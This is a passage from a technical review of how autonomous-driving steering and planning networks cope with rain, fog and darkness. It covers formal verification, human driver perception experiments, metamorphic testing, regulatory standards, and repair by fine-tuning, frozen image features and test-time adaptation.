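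A fair test would compare similar networks with and without past frames, and *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* comes closer to this. With one changed factor, a single-frame network scored 63% and its multi-frame version 61%; with three, they scored 49% and 37%. The multi-frame version was worse throughout, but it had scored only 61% in unchanged conditions, so it lost a smaller share of its score. On this evidence, adding frames is not a reliable defence against bad weather.

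### Proving a limit on the steering

Tests can find weather that makes a network fail, but they can't rule out a failure at an untested strength. Formal verification instead calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every image in a defined set.

The choice of set determines whether the result says anything about weather. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification (2019)* used properties that let every pixel of a DAVE-2 image change by up to 2, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255. Rain changes some pixels far more than that, but in patterns that a few numbers can describe. Ghalan and colleagues used one number, $s$, to blend a clear image with a foggy one from exactly the same position:

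$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{fog}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

Bound propagation then carries the whole range of images through the network. It uses the lowest and highest possible inputs to each layer to calculate limits on that layer's outputs, and repeats this up to the steering value. The true output always lies within these limits, but they can be too wide. Suppose one unit outputs $s$, another outputs $1-s$, and the next layer adds them. The true sum is always 1, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent, so if $s$ runs from 0 to 1, it gives a range of 0 to 2. If $s$ runs only from 0 to 1/16, the range narrows to 0.94 to 1.06. Ghalan and colleagues used a more exact method, CROWN, which replaces each nonlinear function in the network with straight-line upper and lower limits. They also divided the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and took the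 worst result.

They also needed a limit on steering error. Their simulated car could move 67 centimetres from the lane centre before it left the lane. At its fixed speed of 32 km/h, a steering error of 0.84 degrees at the road wheels would move it that far in 1.85 seconds. They certified a network if its error, averaged over the whole lap, could not exceed 0.84 degrees even when the strength of the condition varied freely from place to place. The table compares the certificates with actual drives with the condition at full strength. Size is the number of units that apply the network's non-linear step.

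| Road | Training images | Size | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | 5,152 | Certified, stayed in lane | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane |
| Highway | All conditions | 15,456 | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |
| Arterial | Clear only | 50,944 | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane |
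| Arterial | All conditions | 101,888 | Not certified, stayed in lane | Not certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |

The network stayed in the lane in all five certified cases, though on the arterial road in low sun it used the entire 67-centimetre margin. The arterial network also stayed in the lane in fog and at night, although it was not certified for either. The calculation had shown that some patterns of fog and of darkness, varying along the road, would push its average error about 20% over the limit, but none of the drives included such a pattern.

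The average error was sometimes largest at an intermediate strength of the image change. For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, it was 1.01 times the limit in fog at 41% strength, but only 0.69 times the limit in full fog. In low sun, it was 1.87 times the limit at 60% strength and 0.37 times at full strength, so a test that used only full-strength images would have missed both failures.

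Ghalan and colleagues think these intermediate strengths explain why the network left the lane. But the laps they drove used fog and low sun at full strength, so intermediate strengths can't be the cause there. More likely, the average error, which was within the limit at full strength, hid a brief error large enough to take the car out of its lane.

### What the guarantees leave out

The largest gap in this guarantee is that it averages steering errors over a lap. The arterial route has 133 checked positions, each representing about 1.6 seconds of driving. An error of ten times the limit at one position could carry the car several metres sideways, but would account for less than a tenth of the permitted average. Errors to the left and right on different bends can also cancel out. The team first tried a limit on the single worst frame, but it rejected networks that drove well. They chose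 the 1.85-second figure to match the highway drives. The proof therefore limits the average steering error, but only a few simulated drives support the claim that this keeps the car in its lane.

The error is measured against the same network's steering in clear weather, so a certificate does not prove that the clear-weather steering was right. The images also come from fixed positions along the route, and the camera on a car that has drifted would capture different ones.

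Blending a foggy image with a clear one differs somewhat from thinning the fog. In the haze example with β = 0.02, an object 100 metres away keeps 14% of its contrast. A half-and-half blend with the clear image raises this to 57%, but real fog of half the density would give 37%. Ghalan and colleagues tried a haze formula, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well but affected the network far more strongly than the simulator's own fog did. They left out rain because CARLA draws it with random movement, which a blend of two fixed images cannot represent.

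*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks (2023)* covers rain using an image translation network whose filter strength runs from 0 to 1. For 500 road images, the researchers tried to prove that a network's steering decision would not change.

| Filter strength | Proved for rain | Proved for fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| 0.8 | 70.9% | 61.7% |

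Some decisions on the remaining images may also have been stable, but the calculated limits were too wide to prove it. The proofs cover only the rain that the translation network can generate, including any blur or false detail it adds.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, also used a generator. Theirs builds a small grey road image from eight numbers. They tried to prove, for instance, that steering for moderate bends in one direction would always stay between 0.1 and 0.4. They could not prove this for an NVIDIA-style network when brightness varied by 20% either way. For ResNet18, a larger network, the proof succeeded with brightness variation of up to 40% but not at 50%. Each successful proof took less than two seconds. The proofs hold only for images the generator can produce, which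 may not include real camera images.

Testing can find the same limits as formal verification when a single number describes the image change. *DeepCert (2021)* describes haze, contrast and blur with one number each and calculates how much of each an image classifier can withstand. In a check of 30 samples, ordinary testing found the same thresholds as verification. With only one number to vary, a tester can simply try many values. Verification is more useful when the strength can differ at each of 133 positions, because trying ten strengths at each would mean testing 10¹³³ combinations.

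Network size is also a limit, because calculating the bounds takes more computation for larger networks. The largest network that Ghalan and colleagues verified had nearly as many non-linear units as the DAVE-2-style network they used to train it, which had about 107,000. The path-planning models in recent weather benchmarks are far larger, with up to 10 billion weights.

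## Studies of human drivers in rain, fog and blur

Anyone who calls a network's steering in rain wrong assumes that a person would have steered correctly in the same rain. DeepTest and DeepRoad build this assumption into their rules without testing it. Psychologists have tested parts of it, mostly in driving simulators, and their results support it better for steering than for speed.

### What drivers use to steer

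On a winding road, a driver has to match the curve of the road and keep a proper distance from the lane edges. Land and Horwood (1995), in *Which Parts of the Road Guide Steering*, displayed only certain parts of a simulated road to find out which ones drivers need. To steer accurately at moderate to high speeds, drivers needed both a distant region, which shows how sharply the road bends, and a near region, which shows where the car is in its lane. At low speeds, they needed only the near region.

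The distant region was 2 to 4 degrees below the horizon and the near one 7 to 8 degrees. For a driver whose eyes are 1.2 metres above the road, the distant region is 17 to 34 metres ahead and the near one about 9 metres. A car covers 9 metres in about a second at 30 km/h, but in a third of a second at 100 km/h, which leaves little time to turn into a bend.

This suggests that people can keep steering in fog if they slow down. In very thick fog (β = 0.1 per metre in the haze formula), lane paint nine metres ahead keeps 41% of its contrast, while paint 34 metres ahead keeps only 3%. The driver cannot see the next bend but can still see the nearby lane edges, which are enough to steer by at low speed.

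Yokokohji, Inou and Wilkie write that models with a near and a far point capture many aspects of driver behaviour, but that it remains uncertain what visual information drivers use at each point. A network trained to copy people's steering could therefore match it on a dry road while relying on quite different parts of the image.

### Steering with blurred or dim sight

Drivers at night can usually follow the road long after they can no longer recognise a pedestrian in dark clothes. In 1977, Leibowitz and Owens proposed the selective degradation hypothesis, which is that darkness damages recognition but largely spares the vision people use for guidance. The hypothesis also explains why people drive too fast at night. Steering still feels easy, so they don't notice what they are failing to see. Leibowitz, Owens and Post (1982), in *Nighttime Driving and Visual Degradation*, call the result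 unjustified self-confidence.

In *Effects of luminance, blur, and age on nighttime visual guidance*, Owens and Tyrrell (1999) tested the hypothesis in a simulator. Extreme blur and very dim light reduced drivers' visual acuity, the ability to make out fine detail, but did not disrupt steering accuracy. Narrowing the drivers' field of view disrupted steering without reducing acuity.

A later simulator experiment found the same pattern at higher speed. Ten drivers with an average age of 21 steered along a curvy road at 89 km/h while wearing lenses of up to 10 dioptres, which blur vision severely, and in light as dim as 0.003 candelas per square metre. Neither the blur nor the dim light impaired their steering, but a restricted field of view did. Restricting the field also impaired steering in a second group of ten drivers, who were tested with seven field sizes between 1.7 and 150 degrees.

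The size of the blur helps to explain this. For an eye with a 4-millimetre pupil, a 10-dioptre lens spreads each point into a disc a little over 2 degrees wide. A painted line 10 centimetres wide, seen from 9 metres, spans only 0.6 degrees, so the blur removes it almost completely. A lane 3.6 metres wide spans about 23 degrees at that distance, so its broad shape remains visible.

Brunel University (2011) also reported that 19 drivers in a simulator steered and controlled their speed no worse overall when they wore glasses that blurred their vision. Experiments with so few drivers could have missed a modest effect, but they rule out a failure anywhere near as severe as that of some steering networks in fog.

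None of the experiments used moving drops, wipers or glare from wet asphalt, which limits what they show about driving in rain. Rain after dark also combines blur with low light, and Klein (2008) pointed out that earlier experiments had tested these only separately. Owens and Tyrrell found that older drivers' steering got steadily worse as the light dimmed, but younger drivers' steering did not.

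A driver in heavy rain may hold the lane well and still hit a pedestrian. Ophthalmology Times reports that in a study led by Joanne Wood, with 28 young adults, even moderate blur severely reduced how often drivers recognised pedestrians at night and the distance at which they did so.

### Why fog changes a driver's speed

*Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops* (Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle, 1998) reported that drivers in fog think they are going much more slowly than they are, and speed up as a result. *Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) found the opposite, that drivers in fog overestimate their speed and slow down. It attributed the disagreement to earlier experiments having reduced contrast equally across the scene, whereas real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones.

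Pretto and colleagues compared the two kinds of fog at the same overall contrast. Twelve experienced drivers watched pairs of moving scenes and judged which was faster. Ten others then tried to drive at 40, 60 and 90 km/h without a speedometer. The table gives averages over the three speeds.

| Visibility | Speed that looked as fast as the clear reference scene | Speed people drove |
|---|---|---|
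| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 54.7 km/h | 77.3 km/h |
| Severe fog | 41.7 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Moderate uniform loss of contrast | 95.5 km/h | 93.6 km/h |
| Severe uniform loss of contrast | 95.2 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

In realistic severe fog, a scene moving at 41.7 km/h looked as fast as one moving at about 65 km/h in clear air, and people drove 17% slower than in clear conditions. When contrast was reduced equally at all distances, they drove 19% faster. Two further experiments used an artificial "anti-fog" that hid nearby objects more than distant ones. Asked to drive at 60 km/h, people averaged 53 km/h in fog, 68 in clear air and 104 in anti-fog.

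The absolute speeds are a poor guide to speeds on real roads. The three target speeds average 63 km/h, and people drove about a third faster than that even in clear air, perhaps because the simulated roadside was bare grass. The differences between conditions are more reliable. They show how fog affects drivers' sense of speed, but not whether drivers slow down enough in fog, because people were asked to hold a given speed rather than to drive safely.

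In a later summary in *The effect of contrast on perceived speed in a road-crossing scenario*, Sudkamp, Korec and Souto (2023) accept both findings, that drivers underestimate their speed when contrast falls uniformly and overestimate it when distant objects fade more than near ones. The effect of rain may depend on which kind of contrast loss is stronger. Pretto and colleagues compare uniform loss to looking through dirty glass or a misted windscreen. Ordinary rainfall produces little haze, so a film of water on the windscreen could have more effect and make drivers underestimate their speed. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments drove in rain.

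### People and networks on the same degraded images

Steering experiments with people and with networks use different roads and images, so direct comparisons have to come from object recognition. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known networks on pictures degraded in twelve ways, including blur, noise and low contrast. Both had to assign each picture to one of 16 categories, such as dog or car. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing by the brain.

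People and networks did about equally well with minor colour changes. People were more robust to everything else, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur and noise. As the noise grew stronger, one network called almost every picture a bottle, while people's answers stayed spread across the categories.

Networks trained on one distortion outperformed people on it but barely improved on others. A network trained on images with scattered black and white pixels performed at chance on another kind of noise that looks much the same to people. According to the paper's introduction, raindrops or snowflakes in front of an object hardly impair human recognition, but rain was not among the twelve distortions tested.

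Some later networks have caught up with people in accuracy. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), the best of 52 models matched or beat people on most of 17 sets of unusual images. The largest gains came from training on more images, up to 940 million. People again saw each image for only 0.2 seconds, so their scores understate what a driver can do while watching the road for several seconds in motion.

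The newer models still make different mistakes from people. The 2021 paper measures this with error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance at their levels of accuracy. A person and a network that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of images even if their errors were unrelated, so high agreement alone is little evidence that their errors are related. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. Models agreed with one another far more than they agreed with people.

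In a supervised car, it partly helps that the driver and the network make different mistakes. If each independently misreads 5% of scenes, both misread the same scene only 0.25% of the time, and the driver can correct the network's other mistakes. But the driver has to notice them in time, and cannot tell which scenes need watching from how hard they look.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the same images after sorting them by how hard people found them, instead of by filter setting. Their measure is

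$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{d}-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where $\bar l_{d}$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are people's average scores on distorted and undistorted images, after a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and $s_{ud}$ is the spread of scores on undistorted images. A large negative value means that the distortion made the task much harder for people. Models that combine vision and language had the most consistently human-like errors, but none agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. The paper is less use for choosing between the two main kinds of vision-only network, because its abstract and introduction contradict each other about which is more human-like on mildly distorted images.

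These data also show the limits of human vision. Of 65 combinations of distortion and strength, 58 significantly changed people's accuracy. In 11 of the 65, people did no better than guessing could explain, so those combinations provide no human standard for a network to meet.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, varied 14 distortions continuously, from no visible change to the loss of all visible information. They concluded that the gap in accuracy between people and neural networks is larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested. The best models may therefore match people at the distortion strengths a benchmark includes but do worse at strengths in between.

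### Requirements taken from human tolerance

Testers could use such data to decide how much rain a network ought to withstand. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. To find how much change people can tolerate, they showed about 2,000 people pictures for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether each one contained a car. Each picture had one of eight types of change, including frost, blur and altered brightness, but not rain.

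The team measured each change on a scale from 0 (no visible harm) to 1 (complete loss of visual information) and looked for the point where people's performance dropped significantly. For frost, that point was 0.84 on one set of pictures but 0.61 on another with much lower resolution. A limit measured with one camera may therefore be wrong for another.

None of the 13 networks met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the shortfalls were often small. With frost inside the human limit, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, fell from 99.6% to 99.1%, though this roughly doubled its errors.

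The test is also stricter for networks than for people. People stay within the limit until a drop in their performance is detected, whereas a network must be shown, with 95% confidence, to have no drop at all. A network whose true accuracy did not change would pass only about one time in twenty, so failing does not prove that a network is less robust than a person.

Limits based on recognising cars could still be too lenient for steering, because people can steer through blur that severely reduces their visual acuity. Setting a proper limit for rain would require measuring how well people stay in their lane while driving through it, in a simulator or on a closed track.

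### The argument from human judgement

Together, these studies support a stronger case against rain-induced steering errors than the violation counts do. Rain doesn't change the shape of the road, and a person can still see that shape and would steer much as before. Some networks steer differently, give no sign of uncertainty, and fail in places where a driver supervising them would not expect it.

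Real rain and drawn streaks leave the road unchanged, but generated images sometimes move the road or remove a car.

Experiments on blur and dim light give good support to the claim that a person can still see the road, at least for young drivers with a full field of view. But a raindrop on the windscreen blocks more of a camera's view than a driver's. A drop 5 millimetres wide covers 0.4 degrees for a driver whose eyes are 70 centimetres from the glass, and nearly 6 degrees for a camera 5 centimetres from it. The driver can also lean to one side or look past the drop with the other eye. So a person in the driver's seat may be able to see the road when a person shown the camera's picture could not. Comparing the network with the person shown the picture is a fairer test of the network, but comparing it with the driver matters more for safety.

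Experiments on recorded images and in real cars show that whether networks steer differently depends on the network. The claim that networks give no sign of doubt fits systems that output only a steering value, and it is close to what NHTSA alleges about Tesla's warnings in poor visibility. However, a learned steering system could give a separate warning, so the lack of one comes from particular designs.

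The last claim, about what a supervising driver expects, has the least direct evidence. None of these experiments tested whether people can predict where a steering network would fail in rain. Such predictions seem difficult because humans and machines make different errors, but that difference was found in tests of naming objects in still pictures. The selective degradation hypothesis suggests why drivers might not expect these failures. If people judge a road's difficulty by how easily they could steer it themselves, moderate rain will seem undemanding, and they will relax just when they need to watch the network. An experimenter could test this by stopping a video before each failure and asking drivers whether they would take over.

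### When rain should change the driving

The most serious objection is that good drivers do change what they do in rain, chiefly by slowing down.

*A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents RMT, a tool that lets testers describe the expected change in the network's output with rules in ordinary English, such as "if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, then the ego-vehicle should slow down". (The ego-vehicle is the car under test.) RMT picks out what to change, generates the new image and checks whether the output moves in the required direction. Some of the rules come from official driving handbooks, such as Germany's, which tells people to drive more slowly at night.

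The team trained three designs to predict steering and speed: Epoch, which was also in the DeepTest experiments, and two adapted image-recognition networks, VGG16 and ResNet101. The table gives the share of image pairs that broke each rule.

| Change to the image | Required response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian added | Slow down | 55% | 9% | 13% |
| Pedestrian added | Slow down by at least 30% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
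| Day to night | Slow down | 93% | 29% | 24% |
| Rain drawn on | Keep the same steering | 0.2% | 53% | 0% |
| Rain from a translation network | Keep the same steering | 1.2% | 57% | 0.1% |

Rain changed VGG16's steering on more than half of the images and ResNet101's on almost none, although their average errors on ordinary images were nearly equal, at 2.65 and 2.73 degrees. Both errors are large. If they are angles at the road wheels, as the paper says, an error of 2.7 degrees would take a car more than 80 centimetres off course in ten metres. A network that always output the same angle would pass every test that requires the steering to stay the same, so Epoch's good result in rain may partly reflect an output that hardly responds to the image. Epoch's failure to slow down at night fits that explanation.

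The team also tested rain combined with an added pedestrian. In that test, Epoch broke the rule on 61% to 67% of images with rain alone. The paper doesn't specify the rule, but it was presumably about slowing down, since Epoch's steering had barely changed in rain. If so, the same network could look excellent or poor in rain depending on whether the tester checks steering or speed.

A written rule shows what the tester expects, but those expectations can still be wrong. On the same 532 pairs, VGG16 produced 46 violations when the rule required any reduction in speed for a pedestrian and 509 when it required a 30% reduction, a threshold the handbooks don't specify.

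Deng and colleagues therefore asked people to judge VGG16's responses. They recruited 64 people online, excluded three with less than a year's driving experience, and showed them a sample of 345 image pairs. Raters scored each response from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable) without being told whether it had broken a rule.

For most rules, drivers gave violations a median score of 6, meaning they found the response reasonable, although the paper concludes that they regarded the violations as likely errors. Even when the network failed to slow down at night, the average score was 5. Overall, violations scored slightly higher than responses that obeyed the rules. The sample contained few violations of some rules (only about 5% of the pairs with an added pedestrian), agreement between raters was modest, and none of the images showed rain. Still, the ratings don't support treating every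 violation as a fault.

The objection is much weaker against steering rules, because a driver who slows down for a wet bend still has to follow it.

### Several acceptable angles, and rain that defeats everyone

Another objection is that a road scene has several acceptable steering angles. Luu, Liu and colleagues (2022) address this in *A Sequential Metamorphic Testing Framework for Understanding Automated Driving Systems* by comparing a network's outputs for several altered versions of one image. When they added a red car to a road image, the steering output of Autumn, one of the Udacity networks, stayed at 0.02. With a blue car of the same size in the same place, it became −0.09, a turn in the other direction. Both outputs were within 0.12 of the output for the original image, the permitted change, so an ordinary test would have passed both. The colour of the car ahead should not affect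 steering, so the difference is a sign that the network relies on something it should ignore.

This is a good way to find strange behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is dangerous. The difference between red and blue, 0.11, is within the limit of 0.12. A closed-loop test doesn't need a single correct angle, because many paths keep a car in its lane.

Human drivers also fail in heavy rain. They crash more often in rain, although slippery roads cause some of these crashes, and no driver can follow a lane edge that water has completely hidden. The argument therefore applies only to rain in which a competent person can still steer. The real rain in which the Passat failed was probably of this kind, since a retrained copy of its network could steer in the same conditions. Most image tests can't show that a person could have steered, because nobody measured how people steer with the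 same rain.

### Careful and competent drivers in law

British law also compares self-driving cars with human drivers, but on safety rather than steering angles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for these cars. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver's, because the average includes people who speed or drive tired or drunk.

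The Act covers cars that can drive themselves without a person monitoring the road and ready to intervene, so a manufacturer can't rely on an attentive driver to catch steering errors in rain. The Act needs further regulations before it takes full effect. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to finish this work in the second half of 2027, with small-scale pilots from spring 2026.

The standard will be stricter if regulators apply it to each kind of weather separately rather than to all driving together. Suppose a car crashes half as often as a careful driver on dry roads and twice as often in rain. If a tenth of its driving is in rain and, for simplicity, the careful driver's crash rate is the same in both conditions, the car has 35% fewer crashes overall. It would meet the standard for all driving together but fall far short of it in rain. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by not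 allowing the system to operate in heavy rain, provided the car can recognise heavy rain.

United Nations rules, which many countries apply to new vehicles, contain a more concrete human model. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a simplified model of an attentive driver to determine whether the system could have avoided a low-speed collision. The modelled driver responds to danger only by braking, so it gives no standard for how a person would steer in rain. The UN planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026.

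## Experiments on repair: retraining, adaptation and refusing unfamiliar images

When rain disrupts a steering network, engineers can retrain it, replace the part that processes images, let the network adjust itself on the road, or have the car stop relying on it. Retraining has the strongest results, including the only ones in these experiments from a real car in real rain. But no experiment tested a repaired network in real rain on a road missing from its training data.

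### Retraining on a single recording

The DeepTest team added artificial rain and fog to the frames of one recording, then retrained Epoch on the original data plus a random 66% of the altered images. They tested the network on the remaining 34% and on the unaltered versions of those frames.

| Test images | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 |
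| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |

After retraining, Epoch's error was smaller in rain than in clear weather. Rain doesn't make a road easier to see, so the network had probably memorised parts of the recording. Frames a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical, and a random 66% of the images went into the training set, so about 88% of the test images had at least one adjacent frame with the same weather in that set. The result is good evidence that Epoch can learn to steer through this rain filter on this road, but weak evidence about other rain or roads.

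### Fine-tuning on new roads in a simulator

Lambertenghi and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 simulator study by testing on separate roads. Their DAVE-2-style network drove two newly generated roads while software applied every kind of image change in their collection to its camera images, at five severities. An automatic controller given the route recorded the commands it would have issued at each moment. The team then trained the network on these images and commands in one pass through the data.

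Because the network was driving, the recordings also include the examples of recovery that are rare in recordings of good driving.

The table shows how the network drove before and after fine-tuning, in the simulator's own weather. The times and jitter cover only completed runs.

| Weather | Roads completed, of 14 | Average time | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9, then 11 | 28 s, then 35 s | 2.3%, then 5.2% |
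| Rain | 6, then 11 | 57 s, then 27 s | 3.1%, then 3.4% |
| Snow | 5, then 11 | 49 s, then 27 s | 3.1%, then 4.4% |
| Fog | 2, then 8 | 25 s, then 27 s | 4.2%, then 3.9% |
| Moonlight | 3, then 11 | 98 s, then 25 s | 2.7%, then 4.0% |
| Dark, overcast | 7, then 12 | 37 s, then 24 s | 2.7%, then 3.3% |

The success rate in rain rose from 42% to 78%, the same as the new rate in clear weather. The collection of image changes contained no rain, so the network learned to handle simulated rain from other kinds of damage. (The paper also reports a gain of up to 80 percentage points in dark, overcast conditions. It gives the original success rate there as 5%, but seven failures on 14 roads make 50%, so a zero is probably missing.)

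The success rate in clear weather also rose, from 64% to 78%, so some of the improvement is unrelated to damaged images. The two extra roads and the controller's corrections would probably have helped even with unaltered images. The study includes no network fine-tuned on these additions alone, so their effect can't be separated from that of the damaged images.

Steering jitter increased in every condition except fog. Part of the increase may come from the harder roads that only the fine-tuned network completed.

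The change in speed is more worrying. Before fine-tuning, completed runs took twice as long in rain as in clear weather, but afterwards they took less time in rain. These times are only a rough guide because the sets of completed roads differ. A plausible cause is that the controller aimed for the same speed whatever the images looked like, so its commands taught the network to ignore the weather. This is useful for steering, but the car should still adjust its speed to the weather.

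### Fine-tuning before real rain

For the Passat, Lambertenghi and colleagues made one altered copy of each training image, choosing one of the 41 kinds of change and its severity at random. Each copy kept the human driver's original steering command. With about 292,000 images, each kind of change appeared roughly 7,000 times. They also kept the unaltered images, which doubled the dataset, and left the network's design unchanged. They then alternated runs of the original and fine-tuned networks.

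| Condition | Runs completed, original | Runs completed, fine-tuned | Cross-track error, original | Cross-track error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.18 m | 1.02 m |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.84 m | 1.21 m |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.74 m | 1.47 m |
| Mud | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.78 m | 1.34 m |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.08 m | 1.12 m |

In the four difficult conditions, the fine-tuned network completed all 12 of its runs and the original completed 1 of 12. If the networks were equally good and the runs independent, a result this favourable to the fine-tuned one would occur about once in 200,000 experiments. Each condition had only three runs, but the combined results leave little doubt that this fine-tuned copy drove better.

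It is less certain that the method would work as well again, because the team tested only one copy of each network, and the Estonian road tests showed that networks trained in the same way can drive differently. The team also had no control network that received the same amount of extra training on unaltered images. The fine-tuned network drove slightly closer to the reference line even in normal weather, so extra training may account for some of the gain.

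After fine-tuning, raindrops still increased the network's average cross-track error from 1.02 to 1.47 metres. The network finished the route because it stayed within the available space, but a narrower street might not have had enough room.

The 41 changes also included synthetic raindrops, sun glare and dark splatter much like mud, so the network had been trained on rough imitations of three of the four conditions. Wet ground had no close counterpart, but the original network completed one run on it, so that comparison is weaker.

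The largest limitation is that both networks were trained on the same street. Fine-tuning may only have taught the second one to recognise that street's landmarks through a dirty windscreen, which would be useless elsewhere. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the network in the simulator study improved on roads it had never driven, although it was never exposed to real rain.

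This kind of fine-tuning requires no new driving, and the fine-tuned network takes no longer to process an image than the original.

### Why crude effects can help with real ones

Most of these image changes look little like real weather, but a simplified network with two cues suggests why they can still help. Suppose the network steers by the colour of the verge (cue *a*) and the line of the road edge (cue *b*), with weights $w$ and $1-w$. In clear weather both cues indicate the correct steering, so every value of $w$ gives zero error and training does not favour the road edge.

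Now suppose that image changes add independent errors to the two cues, with typical sizes $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$. The expected squared error and the weight that minimises it are

$$E(w)=w^2\sigma_a^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_b^2,\qquad w^*=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

If the changes disturb the colour by 0.3 and the road edge by 0.1, the best weight on colour is 0.1. A network that started with equal weights would cut its typical error from 0.16 to 0.09. This works in rain even if the changes don't look like rain, as long as they damage the same cues that rain damages.

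The same calculation explains how such training can backfire. If the artificial changes mostly damaged the road edge and left the colours intact, the network would learn to rely on colour, and real rain that dulled the colours would then do more harm than before. This may explain why Yin and colleagues found that training image classifiers with noise made them worse in fog. Training with varied changes is safer than training with a single one, because at least one of them is likely to damage any fragile cue.

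A second experiment in the 2025 study fits this account. Lambertenghi and colleagues fine-tuned a network that labels every pixel of a road scene, again without artificial rain. Its score for overlap between predicted and true areas rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain and from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog. The extra training images came from a new road here too, so the gain doesn't come purely from the image changes.

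### Freezing the part that processes images

*The Constant Eye*, the paper that introduced the navdream benchmark, tests a way to prevent a network from learning fragile cues, rather than removing them afterwards by training on altered images. Wang and colleagues replaced the image-processing layers of three planners with DINOv3, a large network that had already learned general visual features from a huge collection of unlabelled images. They froze its weights so that training on driving data could not change them.

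DINOv3 turns each small patch of the camera image into a list of numbers, called features. A small trainable network, the adapter, shortens these lists and combines information from neighbouring patches, and the planner uses the result to choose a path. Training changes only the adapter and the planner, so DINOv3's features cannot become specialised to the look of the training roads. The planner can still rely on poor cues in those features, but training is less able to create new ones.

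Wang and colleagues compared this with ordinary retraining. They added five of the ten redrawn styles to the original planners' training data, using 40% of the scenes, and tested all the planners on the other five styles and the remaining scenes. The table gives the share of plans that left the drivable area in the unfamiliar styles.

| Planner | Ordinary training | Redrawn images added | Frozen DINOv3 |
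|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 12.5% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| DiffusionDrive | 10.0% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 3.6% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

Retraining with redrawn images helped all three planners, but using frozen features helped more, even though those versions had never trained on a redrawn image. The planners' overall scores followed the same pattern, falling by 3.1% to 5.3% with retraining and by no more than 1% with frozen features.

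The comparison favours DINOv3 because the version in the table has about 840 million weights, roughly 40 times as many as the image network it replaced in LTF. Its size and prior training may therefore contribute as much to the results as freezing does. The test that changed only the freezing, described with the benchmark, supports a smaller benefit. On a harder set of scenes, which includes computer-generated views, the frozen versions scored almost the same as the retrained ones (30.4 against 30.2 for LTF, and 46.7 against 46.8 for GTRS-Dense).

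Freezing DINOv3's weights barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images. A smaller DINOv3 scored 86.4 on the standard test with frozen weights and 86.8 after further training. The main drawback is the computing power needed in the car, since DINOv3 has to process every frame, but the paper gives no running times. Retraining requires redrawn images, which take time to make. The whole benchmark took about 960 hours of GPU time, so the fifth of it used for retraining would account for about 190.

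None of the planners drove a real or simulated car in these tests. Features that remain stable in redrawn images should also help in closed-loop driving, but no image network can restore the information lost when a raindrop hides the road edge.

### Adjusting the network on the road

Test-time adaptation changes a network's weights while it is in use, without a person supplying the correct answers. Fang and colleagues tested a method that makes one small adjustment per frame, guided by two signals.

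The first signal is how uncertain the network is about the objects around it. If it gives an object a probability $q$, the uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

which is 0.69 at $q=0.5$ and 0.33 at $q=0.9$. Lowering the entropy pushes the network towards definite answers, which may be definitely wrong. The second signal is therefore a check on the planned path. The software runs the planner again on an earlier frame and measures the distance between where that plan places the car now and where the car actually is.

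The software adjusts only the scale and offset settings of certain layers. The paper reports that these make up 0.11% of the weights, but the counts it lists work out to about 0.01%. A proposed adjustment must stay close to a running average of earlier settings, and the software keeps it only if it brings the earlier plan closer to the car's actual position.

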